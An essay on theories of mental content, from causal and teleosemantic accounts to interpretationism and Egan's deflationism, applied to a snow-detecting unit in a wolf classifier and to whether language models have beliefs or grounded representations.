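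The theory that a unit means whatever its activity guarantees doesn't rule out enough. Suppose a unit in a network has been active exactly when there is snow. Engineers then show the network dogs on beaches, which it never saw in training, and white sand activates the unit too. We would like to say that the unit misrepresents the sand as snow, but its activity now guarantees only that there is snow or white sand. If that is what the unit means, it is right about the beach. Anything else that activates the unit is added to its meaning in the same way, so the unit can never be wrong. This is the disjunction problem, which Fodor named in 1984 and causal theorists have worked on since.

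The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists several causes that a theory has to exclude if a thought is to mean *dog*, including a fox in poor light, a dose of LSD, and somebody asking what kind of animal is called Fido. Another is the image of the dog on the retina, which is involved even when everything works properly.

Dretske's early answer was to count only what a state guarantees when conditions are right. The height of the alcohol in a thermometer guarantees a temperature as long as the glass has no hole in it. But we need a way to identify the right conditions without already knowing the content. As Ryder notes, recognising a tuba may require good light, whereas recognising a star requires darkness. We could treat beaches as abnormal conditions for the wolf network, but our only reason would be that we already think the unit means *snow*. Someone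 who thought it meant *white ground* would consider beaches normal. Counting only what activated the unit during training doesn't help much either, because sand would also have activated it then if any of the photographs had shown some.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor published his own solution in 1987. He accepted that both dogs and foxes cause thoughts of the dog type, but argued that foxes cause them only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing these thoughts, foxes would stop as well, whereas someone who learned never to confuse the two animals would still think of dogs when seeing dogs. The thought therefore means *dog*, and it is mistaken when a fox causes it. Fodor called this relation asymmetric dependence.

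Asymmetric dependence rules out *wolf* as the unit's content. Wolves activate the unit only through snow, so if snow stopped activating it, wolves would too. But snow would still activate the unit if all the wolves moved to green fields.

But the same test also seems to rule out *snow*. Snow and sand both activate the unit because they produce the same white texture in the pixels, and neither connection depends on the other. If either were green, the other would still activate the unit. Both connections depend on the texture, so by this test the content is *white texture*, and the unit's response to the beach is again correct.

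According to Ryder, Fodor answered this sort of problem for thoughts by arguing that almost any sensory pattern can make someone think of a tuba, even a report in a foreign language they understand. The list of patterns has no end, so Fodor denied that it could be part of a law or be the thought's content. Ryder thinks this reply works only for states that depend on a person's wider beliefs. The wolf network has no such beliefs, and snow can activate the unit by only one route.

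### Millikan and Neander on functions

Teleosemantic theories try to explain how a state can misrepresent something by appealing to the state's function. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for interpretability researchers, gives a standard example of a function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive and so explains why we have hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, even in a heart that has stopped. Similarly, a state could have the function of indicating horses even if it sometimes responds to a cow.

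Ruth Millikan looks for the function in the consumer of a representation, the part of the system that uses it as a guide. Shea explains her theory with honeybees. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances. The direction of the dance varies with the direction of the nectar, and the length of its waggles varies with the distance. The bees that watch are the consumers. Two seconds of vertical waggling might send them 400 metres towards the sun. Selection preserved this response because such flights helped the colony when there was nectar at that spot. So the dance means that there is nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun, and it is false if there is no nectar there.

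The success condition need not hold most of the time. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, but fertilisation explains why sperm exist. The condition must also be specific to the signal. Every dance that worked helped the hive survive, but that doesn't explain why this dance sends bees 400 metres towards the sun.

The wolf unit's consumer is the final layer, which raises the "wolf" score when the unit is active. Raising the score reduced the loss for the 450 wolves on snow and increased it for the 50 dogs on snow. All 500 photographs contained snow, so snow can't distinguish the successes from the failures. Millikan's theory therefore rules out *snow* and favours *wolf*.

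Karen Neander places the function earlier in the process, in what a sensory state is supposed to respond to. A frog's visual cells respond to small, dark, moving things, and selection favoured this response because it led to food. On her view the cells represent small, dark, moving things, whereas Millikan's view suggests that they represent frog food. For the unit, Neander's approach favours *snow*, since training strengthened a response to snow. It rules out *wolf* because wolves tend to stand near the snow that causes the activation but never cause it themselves.

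Neander's view also has to exclude the white texture as the unit's content, though the texture is nearer to the unit in the causal chain than snow is. Her defender could argue that the unit responds to the texture as a means of responding to snow. This reply doesn't imply that the unit represents wolves, because the wolves did not produce the snow.

The beach photograph shows how far apart the four theories are. The table takes Dretske's theory in its strict form.

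| Theory | Content of the active unit | Dog on snow | Dog on white sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1981) | *snow or white sand* | accurate | accurate |
| Fodor | *white texture* | accurate | accurate |
| Neander | *snow* | accurate | in error |
| Millikan | *wolf* | in error | in error |

Millikan's theory is easy to apply here because the unit feeds directly into the final layer. Shea doubts that we can find suitable consumers in the brain, where signals run forwards, backwards and sideways between many areas. We could treat each stage as a consumer of the one before, but then most consumers would only produce further representations, and it is unclear how to define their success without circularity. Networks with many layers have the same problem.

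### What does training select for?

Both Millikan's and Neander's verdicts depend on what training selected. But training adjusted the weights of a single network, whereas natural selection favours some animals over others. Shea doesn't think this difference matters, and he cites Dretske's later work on learning. In Dretske's example, an animal learns to reach to the right when a light comes on, because the light indicates that there will be a peanut there. The light's correlation with the peanut explains why the habit became fixed, without any selection between rival animals, and so it also gives the animal's new internal state its content.

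Training kept the wolf unit both because the unit responded to snow and because snow was correlated with wolves. If half of the wolves and half of the dogs had stood on snow, the unit would still have carried one bit about snow but no information about wolves, and connecting it to the "wolf" score would not have helped in training. Neander's approach takes the content from what the unit responded to, and Millikan's from what made the response useful. The history of training includes both facts, so we can't decide which of them to use by describing that history in more detail.

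Dretske's later theory, based on learning, seems to support *wolf*, as Millikan's does, because information about wolves made the connection useful. His strict theory of 1981 rules *wolf* out. Shea's account probably supports *wolf* as well. If the network's task is to sort wolves from dogs, the unit's correlation with wolves explains the network's success directly, whereas its correlation with snow explains that success only because snow correlates with wolves.

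The remaining candidate is *would be labelled "wolf"*. All the labels in the training set are correct, but if the labellers had called every husky a wolf, training would have reduced the loss by fitting those labels. A use theory based on what actually shaped the weights should therefore ascribe this content rather than *wolf*. The engineers may have cared about wolves and used the labels only as a means, but their intentions already have content, so a realist who appeals to them to avoid this result is no longer explaining the network's content from non-mental facts alone.

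### Swampman

If content depends on history, then something without a history can't represent anything. Philosophers test this consequence with Swampman, who forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp and is an exact duplicate of a living person. He would walk and talk like that person, but teleosemantics implies that he has no thoughts.

There is a simple version of this for networks. Training usually starts from random weights. Imagine that the random numbers for a new network happened to be exactly the weights of the trained wolf network. The lucky network would answer every photograph as the trained one does, and an engineer would find the same faults in it. Yet on a historical theory its unit represents neither snow nor wolves. (An ordinary copy of the trained network is different, because the copy has the weights it has as a result of the training.)

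Shea gives our intuitions about Swampman little weight, but he thinks the case calls for a reason why content should depend on history. One reply is that content's role is to explain success, and at the moment Swampman is created, nothing makes any of his behaviour count as successful, so there is nothing for content to explain. Shea accepts this, but he doesn't think it shows that content requires evolution. As soon as Swampman begins to move around, he learns from feedback and does things that keep him alive. This recent history seems enough to give him successes, and contents that explain them.

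The reply is less convincing for the lucky network, which may never learn anything again. If engineers use it to sort photographs, it will succeed by their standards on the first day. A realist could say that the engineers' purposes give the network the function it lacks, but its contents would then depend on the engineers' minds. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to prefer a theory like Fodor's, which doesn't appeal to history.

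### Language models and the vector grounding problem

A language model learns from text, so we might expect its states to be only about text. Stevan Harnad raised a similar worry in 1990 about older AI programs, which manipulated symbols by fixed rules. He imagined a system that knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. It could look up one string of characters after another and never find out what any of them refers to. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the same problem arises for language models, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols.

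Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it is about, from four other things that researchers call grounding. These connect a representation to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to what two speakers both take for granted, or to a database. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that none of the four can solve the grounding problem alone, because each relies on further representations whose content also needs explaining. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

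Harnad's own solution was to connect symbols to sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière object by imagining an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime. A network trained on millions of these recordings could link the word "football" to images of pitches and the movements of kicking. But it would still only predict the next few seconds of a recording, much as a language model predicts the next word. They conclude that learning from images is neither necessary nor sufficient for referring to the world.

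The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. The system's internal states must have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. Both conditions come from teleosemantics, so anyone who rejects historical theories of content will reject the second. The paper addresses only whether a model's states and outputs are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a model with such states understands language or has a mind.

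The causal condition seems easier to meet. People write about rainstorms partly because rainstorms happen, so text carries information about the weather. The connection is indirect, but Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a later blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem* that most of us also know about quarks and ancient cities only through books, instruments and other people. They admit that a model differs substantially from the biological case because it depends completely on such sources. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World (2026)* gives a related account of how the connection could work, in which people's references to things leave traces in how words relate to each other, and training can turn these traces into stable numerical relations inside a model.

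The selection condition is harder, and we need to separate two stages of training. In pre-training, a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Further training makes it more helpful, harmless and accurate, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly.

Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this later stage as their clearest case. Whether an answer about uranium is true depends on uranium. If training strengthens certain internal states because they help the model give true answers, it strengthens them for carrying information about the world. But raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so the training may favour states that track the raters' opinions rather than the facts, just as the wolf network's loss depended on its labels. The problem is smaller when success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention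 newer systems that learn to control robots, in which some internal states persist because they help the system choose actions that have the right effects in the world.

They are more tentative about pre-training. Their best example is a model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game. Keeping track of the pieces helps it predict the next move, so training may select internal states for tracking them. Experiments suggest that such models do encode the board in a way that affects their output. But a list of moves fully determines the position, and most text doesn't determine the facts about its subject so completely. A model predicting a page by someone who thinks the earth is flat does better by tracking the writer's beliefs than by tracking the facts. Pre-training alone therefore often leaves it unclear whether a state represents how things are or what a certain kind of writer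 would say about them.

### Can a text predictor be wrong only about the next token?

In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, the participant called Steve takes this worry further. When a language model writes that the earth is flat, we call it a mistake. But the model may be predicting the next token well, in which case it succeeds by its own standard and fails only by ours. On this view, a text predictor could misrepresent the next token but not the earth.

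As stated, the objection would also rule out the specific contents we ascribe to animals. Natural selection rewards survival and reproduction, but we don't conclude that a frog can be wrong only about how many offspring it will have, or that a honeybee's dance means the hive will survive. Millikan gets a more specific content by asking why a particular signal and the response to it contributed to survival and reproduction. We can ask the same about a state in a board-game model. If the state helped reduce the loss by tracking whether a certain square was occupied, it misrepresents the board when it is active and the square is empty, even if the predicted move is legal.

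Predicting text does not by itself prevent a model from representing things other than text. But we have to show, for each state, that tracking the world explains the state's usefulness better than tracking what people write does. This looks feasible for board games, but it will be much harder for the shape of the earth if we consider pre-training alone.

One reader of the dialogue proposed doing without functions altogether. If a cow in the dark activates someone's horse neuron, we can tell whether this was an error by looking at what the person goes on to predict. Someone who expects to see a horse by torchlight, and then sees a cow, was wrong. The reader pointed out that this also works for telling stars from comets, which may never have mattered to anyone's survival. Another advantage is that the idea covers Swampman. But it assumes that the expectation is already about a horse, and a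 theory of content should explain that too.

### When realist theories disagree

A realist holds that the facts settle what the unit represents. Yet realists who agree on all the facts about the wolf network give different answers, which is awkward for their view. Disagreement alone doesn't refute them, since there can be a right answer that nobody has established yet. The greater difficulty is that they often choose between theories by rejecting those whose ascriptions seem wrong.

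This is reasonable up to a point, since it gives us grounds to dismiss the theory that every unit represents the temperature of its chip. It doesn't help with the wolf unit, because nobody has a settled opinion about that unit's content that a theory should match. If we choose Neander's theory because we feel that the unit means *snow*, we can't then use the theory as evidence that it does.

Shea thinks that testing theories this way has reached an impasse of conflicting intuitions, and he sees no reason why intuitions about such states should be reliable. He would instead test a theory by whether the contents it assigns help explain success and failure. That is a better test, but it doesn't clearly decide between *snow* and *wolf*. Either content helps explain the network's failures with sled dogs, and the explanations differ only over where the error occurred.

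A pluralist can reply that the two ascriptions answer different questions. An explanation of how the network picks out features of a photograph should mention snow, and an explanation of why training connected the unit to the "wolf" score should mention wolves. Both relations are real, and once the question is fixed, the facts settle which one answers it. This reply would keep most of what realists want, but it gives up the idea that the unit has one content regardless of what anybody is asking. It also goes further than Shea's pluralism, which allows different relations to fix content in different systems but still expects a reasonably determinate content in each case. A pluralist who goes this far is close to Egan, who denies that any such relation is privileged.

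## Interpretationism: the best interpretation settles what a system thinks

Realists usually begin with small parts, such as the snow unit, and hope to work up to what a whole system thinks. Interpretationists begin with the whole system. They ask which beliefs and desires would make the most sense of everything it does, and they hold that the system has those beliefs and desires. (Some philosophers call the view interpretivism.)

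Suppose Ann drags her bins to the kerb, and the lorry comes on Tuesdays. Her neighbour says she thinks it is Tuesday, since that belief, together with a wish to have the bins emptied, explains what she is doing. For a realist, this reasoning is only evidence, and something else makes the remark correct, such as the history of a state in Ann's brain. For an interpretationist, the principles behind the neighbour's reasoning explain both why he ascribes the belief and what makes the ascription correct, which is that it belongs to the interpretation of Ann that best satisfies those principles. He could still be wrong, because there would be a better interpretation if Ann had told everyone that it was Monday and that she was putting the bins out early.

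### Davidson's speaker and Lewis's Karl

In his 1973 article "Radical Interpretation", Donald Davidson imagines someone trying to understand a speaker without a dictionary or any prior knowledge of what the speaker believes. The interpreter can only observe which sentences the speaker accepts as true and when. If Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining near him, and rarely at other times, the sentence probably means that it is raining.

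But this works only if Kurt can tell when it is raining. Which sentences people accept depends both on what the sentences mean and on what the people believe, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither. Davidson concluded that an interpreter has to "deliver simultaneously a theory of belief and a theory of meaning" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025, *AI Wellbeing*). His solution was the principle of charity, which has the interpreter assume that the speaker is right about most things, as the interpreter sees them, and work out what the sentences would then have to mean. In one of his examples, you are watching a ketch sail past and your friend admires the "yawl". Ketches and yawls differ in where the smaller mast stands. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably sees the mast and uses the word differently from you.

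David Lewis replied to Davidson in 1974 with the example of Karl. We want to know what Karl believes, desires and means, and we begin with every fact about him as a physical system, including the facts about his brain. Chalmers explains that including the brain is the important difference, because Davidson's interpreter never uses facts about it. Lewis knew that nobody will ever have so much information about a person. He used the example to ask how the physical facts determine the mental ones.

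### Charity and rationality

Lewis listed six principles for interpreting Karl, and two of them matter most for ascribing beliefs and desires. One is the rationalization principle, which is that we should ascribe beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does. If Karl takes an umbrella when he goes out, this principle rules out an interpretation on which he expects a dry day, dislikes carrying things and has no other use for an umbrella.

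It still leaves many other interpretations. Perhaps Karl expects sunshine, longs to be rained on and thinks that umbrellas attract clouds, which would give him an excellent reason to take one. Even among sensible interpretations, different combinations of belief and desire can explain the same action. If carrying the umbrella would annoy Karl by 1 unit and a soaking would annoy him by 4, he should take it whenever he thinks the chance of rain is above 1/4. If a soaking would annoy him by 20, he should take it whenever he thinks the chance is above 1/20. So we can't tell from the umbrella alone whether he is fairly confident of rain or thinks it unlikely but would hate to get wet.

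Lewis's principle of charity narrows the choice by requiring us to ascribe the beliefs and desires that Karl ought to have, given his evidence and upbringing. It rules out the sunshine interpretation if Karl has just looked up at black clouds and nothing in his life would have given him a longing for rain.

Lewis's version of charity differs from Davidson's, which favours interpretations that make people's beliefs true. Someone whose teachers and books all said that the earth is flat ought, on that evidence, to believe it, so Lewis would expect them to have this false belief. For Davidson, attributing it to them counts against an interpretation. The difference would matter when interpreting a network trained on false statements.

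Neither principle requires Karl to be perfect, so he can still forget his umbrella. Each mistake an interpretation leaves unexplained counts against it, but even the best interpretation may leave some unexplained.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, we work out how current flows through its circuits. From the design stance, we use our knowledge of what its program does. From the intentional stance, we assume that it wants to win and knows the rules and the position, and we predict that it will make a good move. This lets someone who has never seen the code predict that the computer will take an undefended queen. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict well from the intentional stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

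Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply interpretationism to a character in Smallville, a simulated town where each resident consists of a language model attached to a memory file. The character visited every other resident, invited them to a Valentine's Day party and asked what they would like to do there. It is hard to say what these conversations had in common without mentioning the goal of holding a party. The researchers had written that goal into the character's initial description, so we can check the ascription. But an interpretationist would ascribe the goal even without finding it in a file, because the behaviour is enough to justify it.

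One might suspect that such goals exist only in the eye of the beholder. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett answered with pictures made of dots, which show alternating black and white blocks with some dots flipped at random. Take a picture of 900 dots. Listing them one by one takes 900 bits. Alternatively, we can state the rule for the blocks and then specify the exceptions. If a proportion *p* of the dots is flipped, an efficient code for the exceptions needs about 900 × *H*(*p*) bits, where

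*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are flipped and about 730 if 25% are. If half are flipped, it takes 900 bits, so the rule saves nothing. On Dennett's view, a pattern is real if using it gives a description that is shorter than the full list, exceptions included, even if nobody has noticed the pattern.

Beliefs and desires are supposed to be patterns of this kind in behaviour. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's body from physics alone. They would still miss that the order for shares would also have gone through if the broker had used different words or a different telephone.

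### Evidence, constitution and usefulness

People who say that we should understand minds through interpretation may mean any of three things. They may mean that interpretation is how we find out what someone thinks. A realist can agree, since the evidence for a belief need not be what the belief consists in. They may mean that having a belief consists in being interpretable as having it. Or they may mean only that interpreting things in this way is useful, just as it is useful for navigators to treat the stars as fixed to a giant sphere around the earth, although there is no such sphere.

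Only the claim about what belief consists in is a metaphysics of content. To see how it differs from the others, suppose that the best interpretation of Ann includes the belief that it is Tuesday, but that according to the best realist theory, nothing in her brain has this content. If interpretation is only evidence of what she believes, the evidence is misleading in this case. If belief consists in interpretability, Ann thinks it is Tuesday and the realist theory is wrong about belief. If interpretation is merely useful, we can still talk as if she thinks it is Tuesday without claiming that she does.

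Some philosophers took Dennett to be claiming only that ascribing beliefs is useful, and he wrote "Real Patterns" partly to answer them. A cautious position falls between treating interpretability as evidence of belief and treating it as what constitutes belief. On this view, a system has a belief exactly when it can be interpreted as having it, but neither fact consists in the other. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who take the distinction from the philosopher William Child, need only this weaker thesis because they want to know which AI systems have beliefs. It would not explain what makes an ascription correct, though, since the two facts could always go together if both depended on a third.

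### Computational interpretation and quasi-beliefs

For AI, Chalmers proposes what he calls computational interpretation. The interpreter starts from the computational facts about a system and the relevant facts about its environment, and solves for its propositional attitudes. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Engineers can know nearly all of this, so a task that was imaginary for Karl becomes a practical one. (Chalmers wants to automate it by logging a system's attitudes over time.)

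Computational interpretation doesn't presuppose interpretationism. A follower of Millikan could start from the same facts and use a theory of functions to work out the attitudes. An interpretationist would use principles of charity and rationality, and would probably use the network's training history where Lewis used Karl's upbringing. But while we have a rough idea of which desires are reasonable for a person with a certain life, we have much less idea of which are reasonable for a program that has only ever predicted text.

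Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the systems we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) quotes his definition, on which a system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behaviour is interpretable as that of something that believes *p*, according to an appropriate scheme of interpretation. An interpretationist would offer the same condition as a theory of belief. Chalmers notes that most philosophers reject that theory, so he uses the condition only to stipulate what "quasi-belief" means. He calls this position quasi-interpretivism.

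Ascribing quasi-beliefs is more than a useful way of talking, because there are facts about how a system's behaviour can be interpreted, and people can get quasi-beliefs wrong. But it leaves open whether language models have beliefs, which Congdon finds unsatisfying because we will eventually want to know whether a quasi-belief is also a belief. He also objects that a user can immediately invert a model's quasi-beliefs by telling it to play a villain, which suggests to him that they were only predictions about what a certain character would say.

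An interpreter can answer the second objection by taking the whole conversation into account. We don't think that an actor playing Macbeth wants to kill a king, because we know about the play. Similarly, the instruction to act as a villain is part of the evidence, and the best interpretation may be that the system is pretending. Chalmers also ties quasi-agents to particular threads of conversation, not to the model as a whole, so two conversations with the same model can involve different quasi-beliefs without contradiction. We can test whether enough remains constant when nobody has asked for a performance.

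### One number for sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single degree of belief could predict a model's answers to different questions. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They gave each model sixteen prompts per case. One asked for a numerical probability, such as the probability that the patient had the disease, and two asked for rougher estimates. The other thirteen asked for decisions, such as whether to test the patient.

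For each case, Smolin and Wilder looked for one number *z* between 0 and 1 that would account for all sixteen answers. They connected it to each yes-or-no decision *j* by

log [*p*ⱼ / (1 − *p*ⱼ)] = αⱼ + βⱼ log [*z* / (1 − *z*)], with βⱼ > 0,

where *p*ⱼ is the probability that the model answers yes, and αⱼ and βⱼ are fitted constants. The requirement that βⱼ be positive means that a model with a higher degree of belief in the disease must be more likely to order the test. Smolin and Wilder point out that without restrictions of this sort, one number could encode any behaviour at all. The restriction does the job of the rationality principle, and success means little without it.

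Many of the prompts also specified the stakes, which helps with the umbrella problem. If missing a case is *r* times as bad as a false alarm, a model that minimises expected loss should act whenever its degree of belief exceeds 1/(*r* + 1). If *r* is 19, the threshold is 5%.

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a *z* inferred from some of the answers would predict the rest. For the most capable models, it predicted them well. When they inferred *z* from the probability estimates and predicted the decisions, or the other way round, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement. Weaker models were much less predictable, and when the prompt described the same decision as a bet, they often needed a higher *z* before they would act.

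This is good evidence of a real pattern in Dennett's sense, at least for isolated decisions about a yes-or-no question. It is not evidence that belief consists in such a pattern, and Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. The results also don't settle whether the number is a degree of belief that the patient has kidney disease or that a doctor would say so. Either belief would produce much the same answers, for the same reason that *wolf* and *would be labelled "wolf"* were hard to separate.

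### Thermostats, ELIZA and a giant table

Perhaps the most common complaint about interpretationism is that it ascribes minds to too many things. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that it ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act, so on their approach suitable behaviour alone would not be enough for a mind.

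Dennett himself raised the extreme case of a lectern, which behaves exactly as if it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. But we could already predict that it would stay where it is, so the belief and the desire add nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report a similar reply from him about thermometers. Being interpretable as a believer makes something a believer only if the interpretation explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. The same reply covers an ordinary thermostat, since talk of its beliefs would add nothing to "it turns on the heating below 70 degrees".

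This gives the right result for thermostats, but it leaves open what makes one explanation better than another. A chess program also has a fairly short description: it searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions. Anyone who could carry out that search in their head would have little use for the idea that the program wants to win. Dennett can reply that the pattern is there even for someone who doesn't need it, as in the stockbroker's case. But he still has to decide how to weigh accuracy against ease of use when judging explanations, and ease of use depends on who is explaining.

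ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, looks for keywords in what the user types and fits them into stock replies, many of them questions. Congdon suggests that we could say it quasi-desires to know more about the person it is talking to. This interpretation fits the first few exchanges, but it also leads us to expect that ELIZA will use what it learns. If you said your mother had died and later that she was coming to dinner, we would expect it to ask what you meant. It is more likely to tell you to say more about your family, as its keyword rules predict. Congdon thinks the difference between ELIZA and a modern language model isn't one of degree. The interpretationist thinks it is, because the difference lies in how many predictions turn out right as the conversation gets longer.

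A robot vacuum cleaner is a harder case for interpretationism. Congdon quotes Chalmers's remark that a Roomba with a map can be interpreted as believing that the flat has a certain shape and wanting to cover the floor. Chalmers is content to say that even simple systems have quasi-beliefs. This is harder to say of real beliefs, so an interpretationist about real belief must either accept that the Roomba has a few simple ones or require a richer pattern. Accepting them is less absurd than it sounds, since the map lets the machine find a new route when someone moves a chair.

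The hardest case is a machine Ned Block described in 1981, which stores every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour and replies by looking up what comes next. Nobody could build it, because the table would be too large. Even conversations of 1,000 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ strings, and although only a tiny fraction make sense, the table would still need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the machine would talk just as a person does, so an interpreter who only observes conversation would have to ascribe a person's beliefs to it.

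An interpretationist could accept this result, or dismiss the case because it is impossible. Lewis's version allows a better reply, because his interpreter can look inside the system. Changing one of Ann's beliefs changes many of the things she says and does, whereas changing one entry in the table changes only one reply. An interpreter who requires a single belief to help produce many different actions can therefore deny that the table has any beliefs. But behaviour then no longer settles what a system thinks, and the view moves some way towards realism.

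### When interpretations or interpreters disagree

Two interpretations might satisfy the principles equally well and still differ. Davidson compared some such cases to measuring temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, where the numbers differ but the temperature is the same. The comparison holds if a difference in the meanings we ascribe offsets the difference in beliefs. It doesn't help with the frog, because which of its responses are errors depends on whether we ascribe the content *fly* or *small, dark, moving thing*.

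Lewis was confident that no two interpretations really tie for best. If someone proved that the known principles allowed two perfect but different solutions, he would conclude that we hadn't found all the principles yet. Dennett was willing to accept ties, and thought that two people could find different real patterns in the same behaviour with no further fact to decide between them. We can keep the correctness standard despite ties by calling an ascription correct if every best interpretation includes it, mistaken if none does, and indeterminate if they are split. But if most ascriptions turned out to be indeterminate, interpretationism would have joined the two standards only by giving up much of what we wanted from correctness.

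An interpretationist must also say whose interpretation counts. According to a passage in Congdon, Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who think that a new entity with its own beliefs and projects has emerged from their conversations with a language model. If their actual interpretations settled the matter, they could not be mistaken. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) discusses Jonathan Birch's opposing view that such characters are mere projections by the user. The paper proposes comparing a model that ascribes a mind to the character with models that don't, for accuracy, tractability and robustness.

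Interpretationists generally answer that the interpretation that counts is the one a fully informed interpreter would reach. No such person needs to exist, just as a proof can be valid before anybody checks it. This also avoids the regress that Ryder raised, in which every interpreter's thoughts need another interpreter. But the principles still refer to what Karl ought to believe and what counts as a good reason, and Davidson didn't think we could restate these norms in physical terms. If he was right, interpretationism fails Egan's naturalistic condition, although Stich would not count that as an objection.

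### Back to the wolf network

Suppose we interpret the wolf network from its behaviour alone. It answers "wolf" for a photograph of a dog on snow, so if it has beliefs at all, it wrongly believes that the photograph shows a wolf. We can't say whether the unit meant *snow* or *wolf*, because the network gives the same answers either way. We wouldn't even know the unit existed, since a network that spread the same work over twenty units could behave identically. Davidson and Dennett can reply that this isn't a flaw in their view, because beliefs belong to Ann and not to her neurons, and the question about the unit may have no answer.

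Lewis's and Chalmers's interpreters can see the unit, and might give it whatever content best fits the interpretation of the whole network. If charity means avoiding error, *snow* is a better choice than *wolf*, because *wolf* makes the unit wrong for 50 of the 500 training photographs that activate it, while *snow* makes it wrong for none. But once we include photographs of beaches, the same reasoning favours *snow or white sand*, which brings back the disjunction problem. In 1983 Lewis added a preference for contents that pick out natural categories over those that pick out arbitrary ones. That would count against *snow or white sand*, but *white texture* is not obviously arbitrary, and it also fits the beach photographs without error.

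Another option is to use interpretation only for beliefs and desires. Chalmers mentions a theory by J. Robert G. Williams that combines teleosemantics for perception with interpretationism for cognition. The unit would then get its content from its function, and the principles of charity and rationality would apply only to what the system does with it. This division seems sensible, but it leaves the choice between *snow* and *wolf* to teleosemantics, and Neander and Millikan disagreed about that choice.

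## Deflationism: ascribed content serves the explainer's purposes

Neander and Millikan each think that one relation between a state and the world fixes what the state is about. Frances Egan denies that any relation does this. On her view, which she calls deflationism, whether we say that the wolf unit represents snow or wolves should depend on what we want to explain. Her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation* applies this view to cognitive science, everyday talk about beliefs, and perception.

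Egan builds the view from three claims. We can treat a state as a representation without assuming any special relation between it and what it is about. A state's content isn't essential to it, since the same kind of state could have had a different content or none. And people always ascribe content for pragmatic reasons, to describe features of a mind that are not themselves about anything.

The states are still real. Egan compares representational vehicles to genes, which biologists pick out by their role in producing proteins while ignoring much of their chemistry. The vehicles would have the same causal roles even if nobody interpreted them, so she doesn't consider herself an interpretationist.

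### The parts of a computational theory

Computational theories in psychology and neuroscience describe causal processes in the brain as mathematical ones. Egan's simplest example is a device that adds. We can pair its physical states with numbers so that entering the state paired with 2 and then the state paired with 3 causes it to enter the state paired with 5, and likewise for other sums. She splits this pairing into two steps. A realization function picks out the physical differences that matter, such as which patterns of firing count as the same state, and an interpretation function assigns numbers to the states. The states have their effects only through their physical properties.

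Egan (2013), in *How to think about mental content*, takes a more realistic example from David Marr's 1982 theory of vision. An early stage of the visual system filters the image on the retina, and Marr describes the filter by the function it computes,

∇²(*G* ∗ *I*),

where *I* is the light intensity at each point. *G* is a bell-shaped weighting (a Gaussian) that averages each point with its neighbours, which blurs away small irregularities. The Laplacian, ∇², then measures how the rate of change itself changes from place to place.

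Suppose the intensities along one row of the blurred image are 10, 10, 12, 18, 20 and 20. The steps between neighbours are 0, 2, 6, 2 and 0, and the differences between successive steps are 2, 4, −4 and −2. The sign changes between 4 and −4, where the brightness rises fastest, from 12 to 18. Marr calls such a point a zero-crossing, and his theory uses zero-crossings to detect edges.

The calculation is not specific to light. If the numbers were the loudness of a sound at successive moments, the same calculation would find where the volume rises fastest. Egan points out that the mechanism would compute the same function if it were part of an ear, or if light behaved quite differently. Besides the function, a computational theory specifies the algorithms the system uses to compute it, the structures those algorithms use, and how neurons realise them.

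This doesn't yet explain how anybody sees the edge of a table, because computing the Laplacian helps with seeing only in some environments. Egan therefore adds an ecological component, made up of general facts about the organism's normal surroundings, including reliable correlations between its internal states and things outside it. For example, sharp changes in intensity that coincide at several degrees of blurring usually come from something physical, such as the boundary of an object or a change in illumination. She calls these parts together the theory proper and holds that they are enough to explain why the system succeeds at its task and why it sometimes fails.

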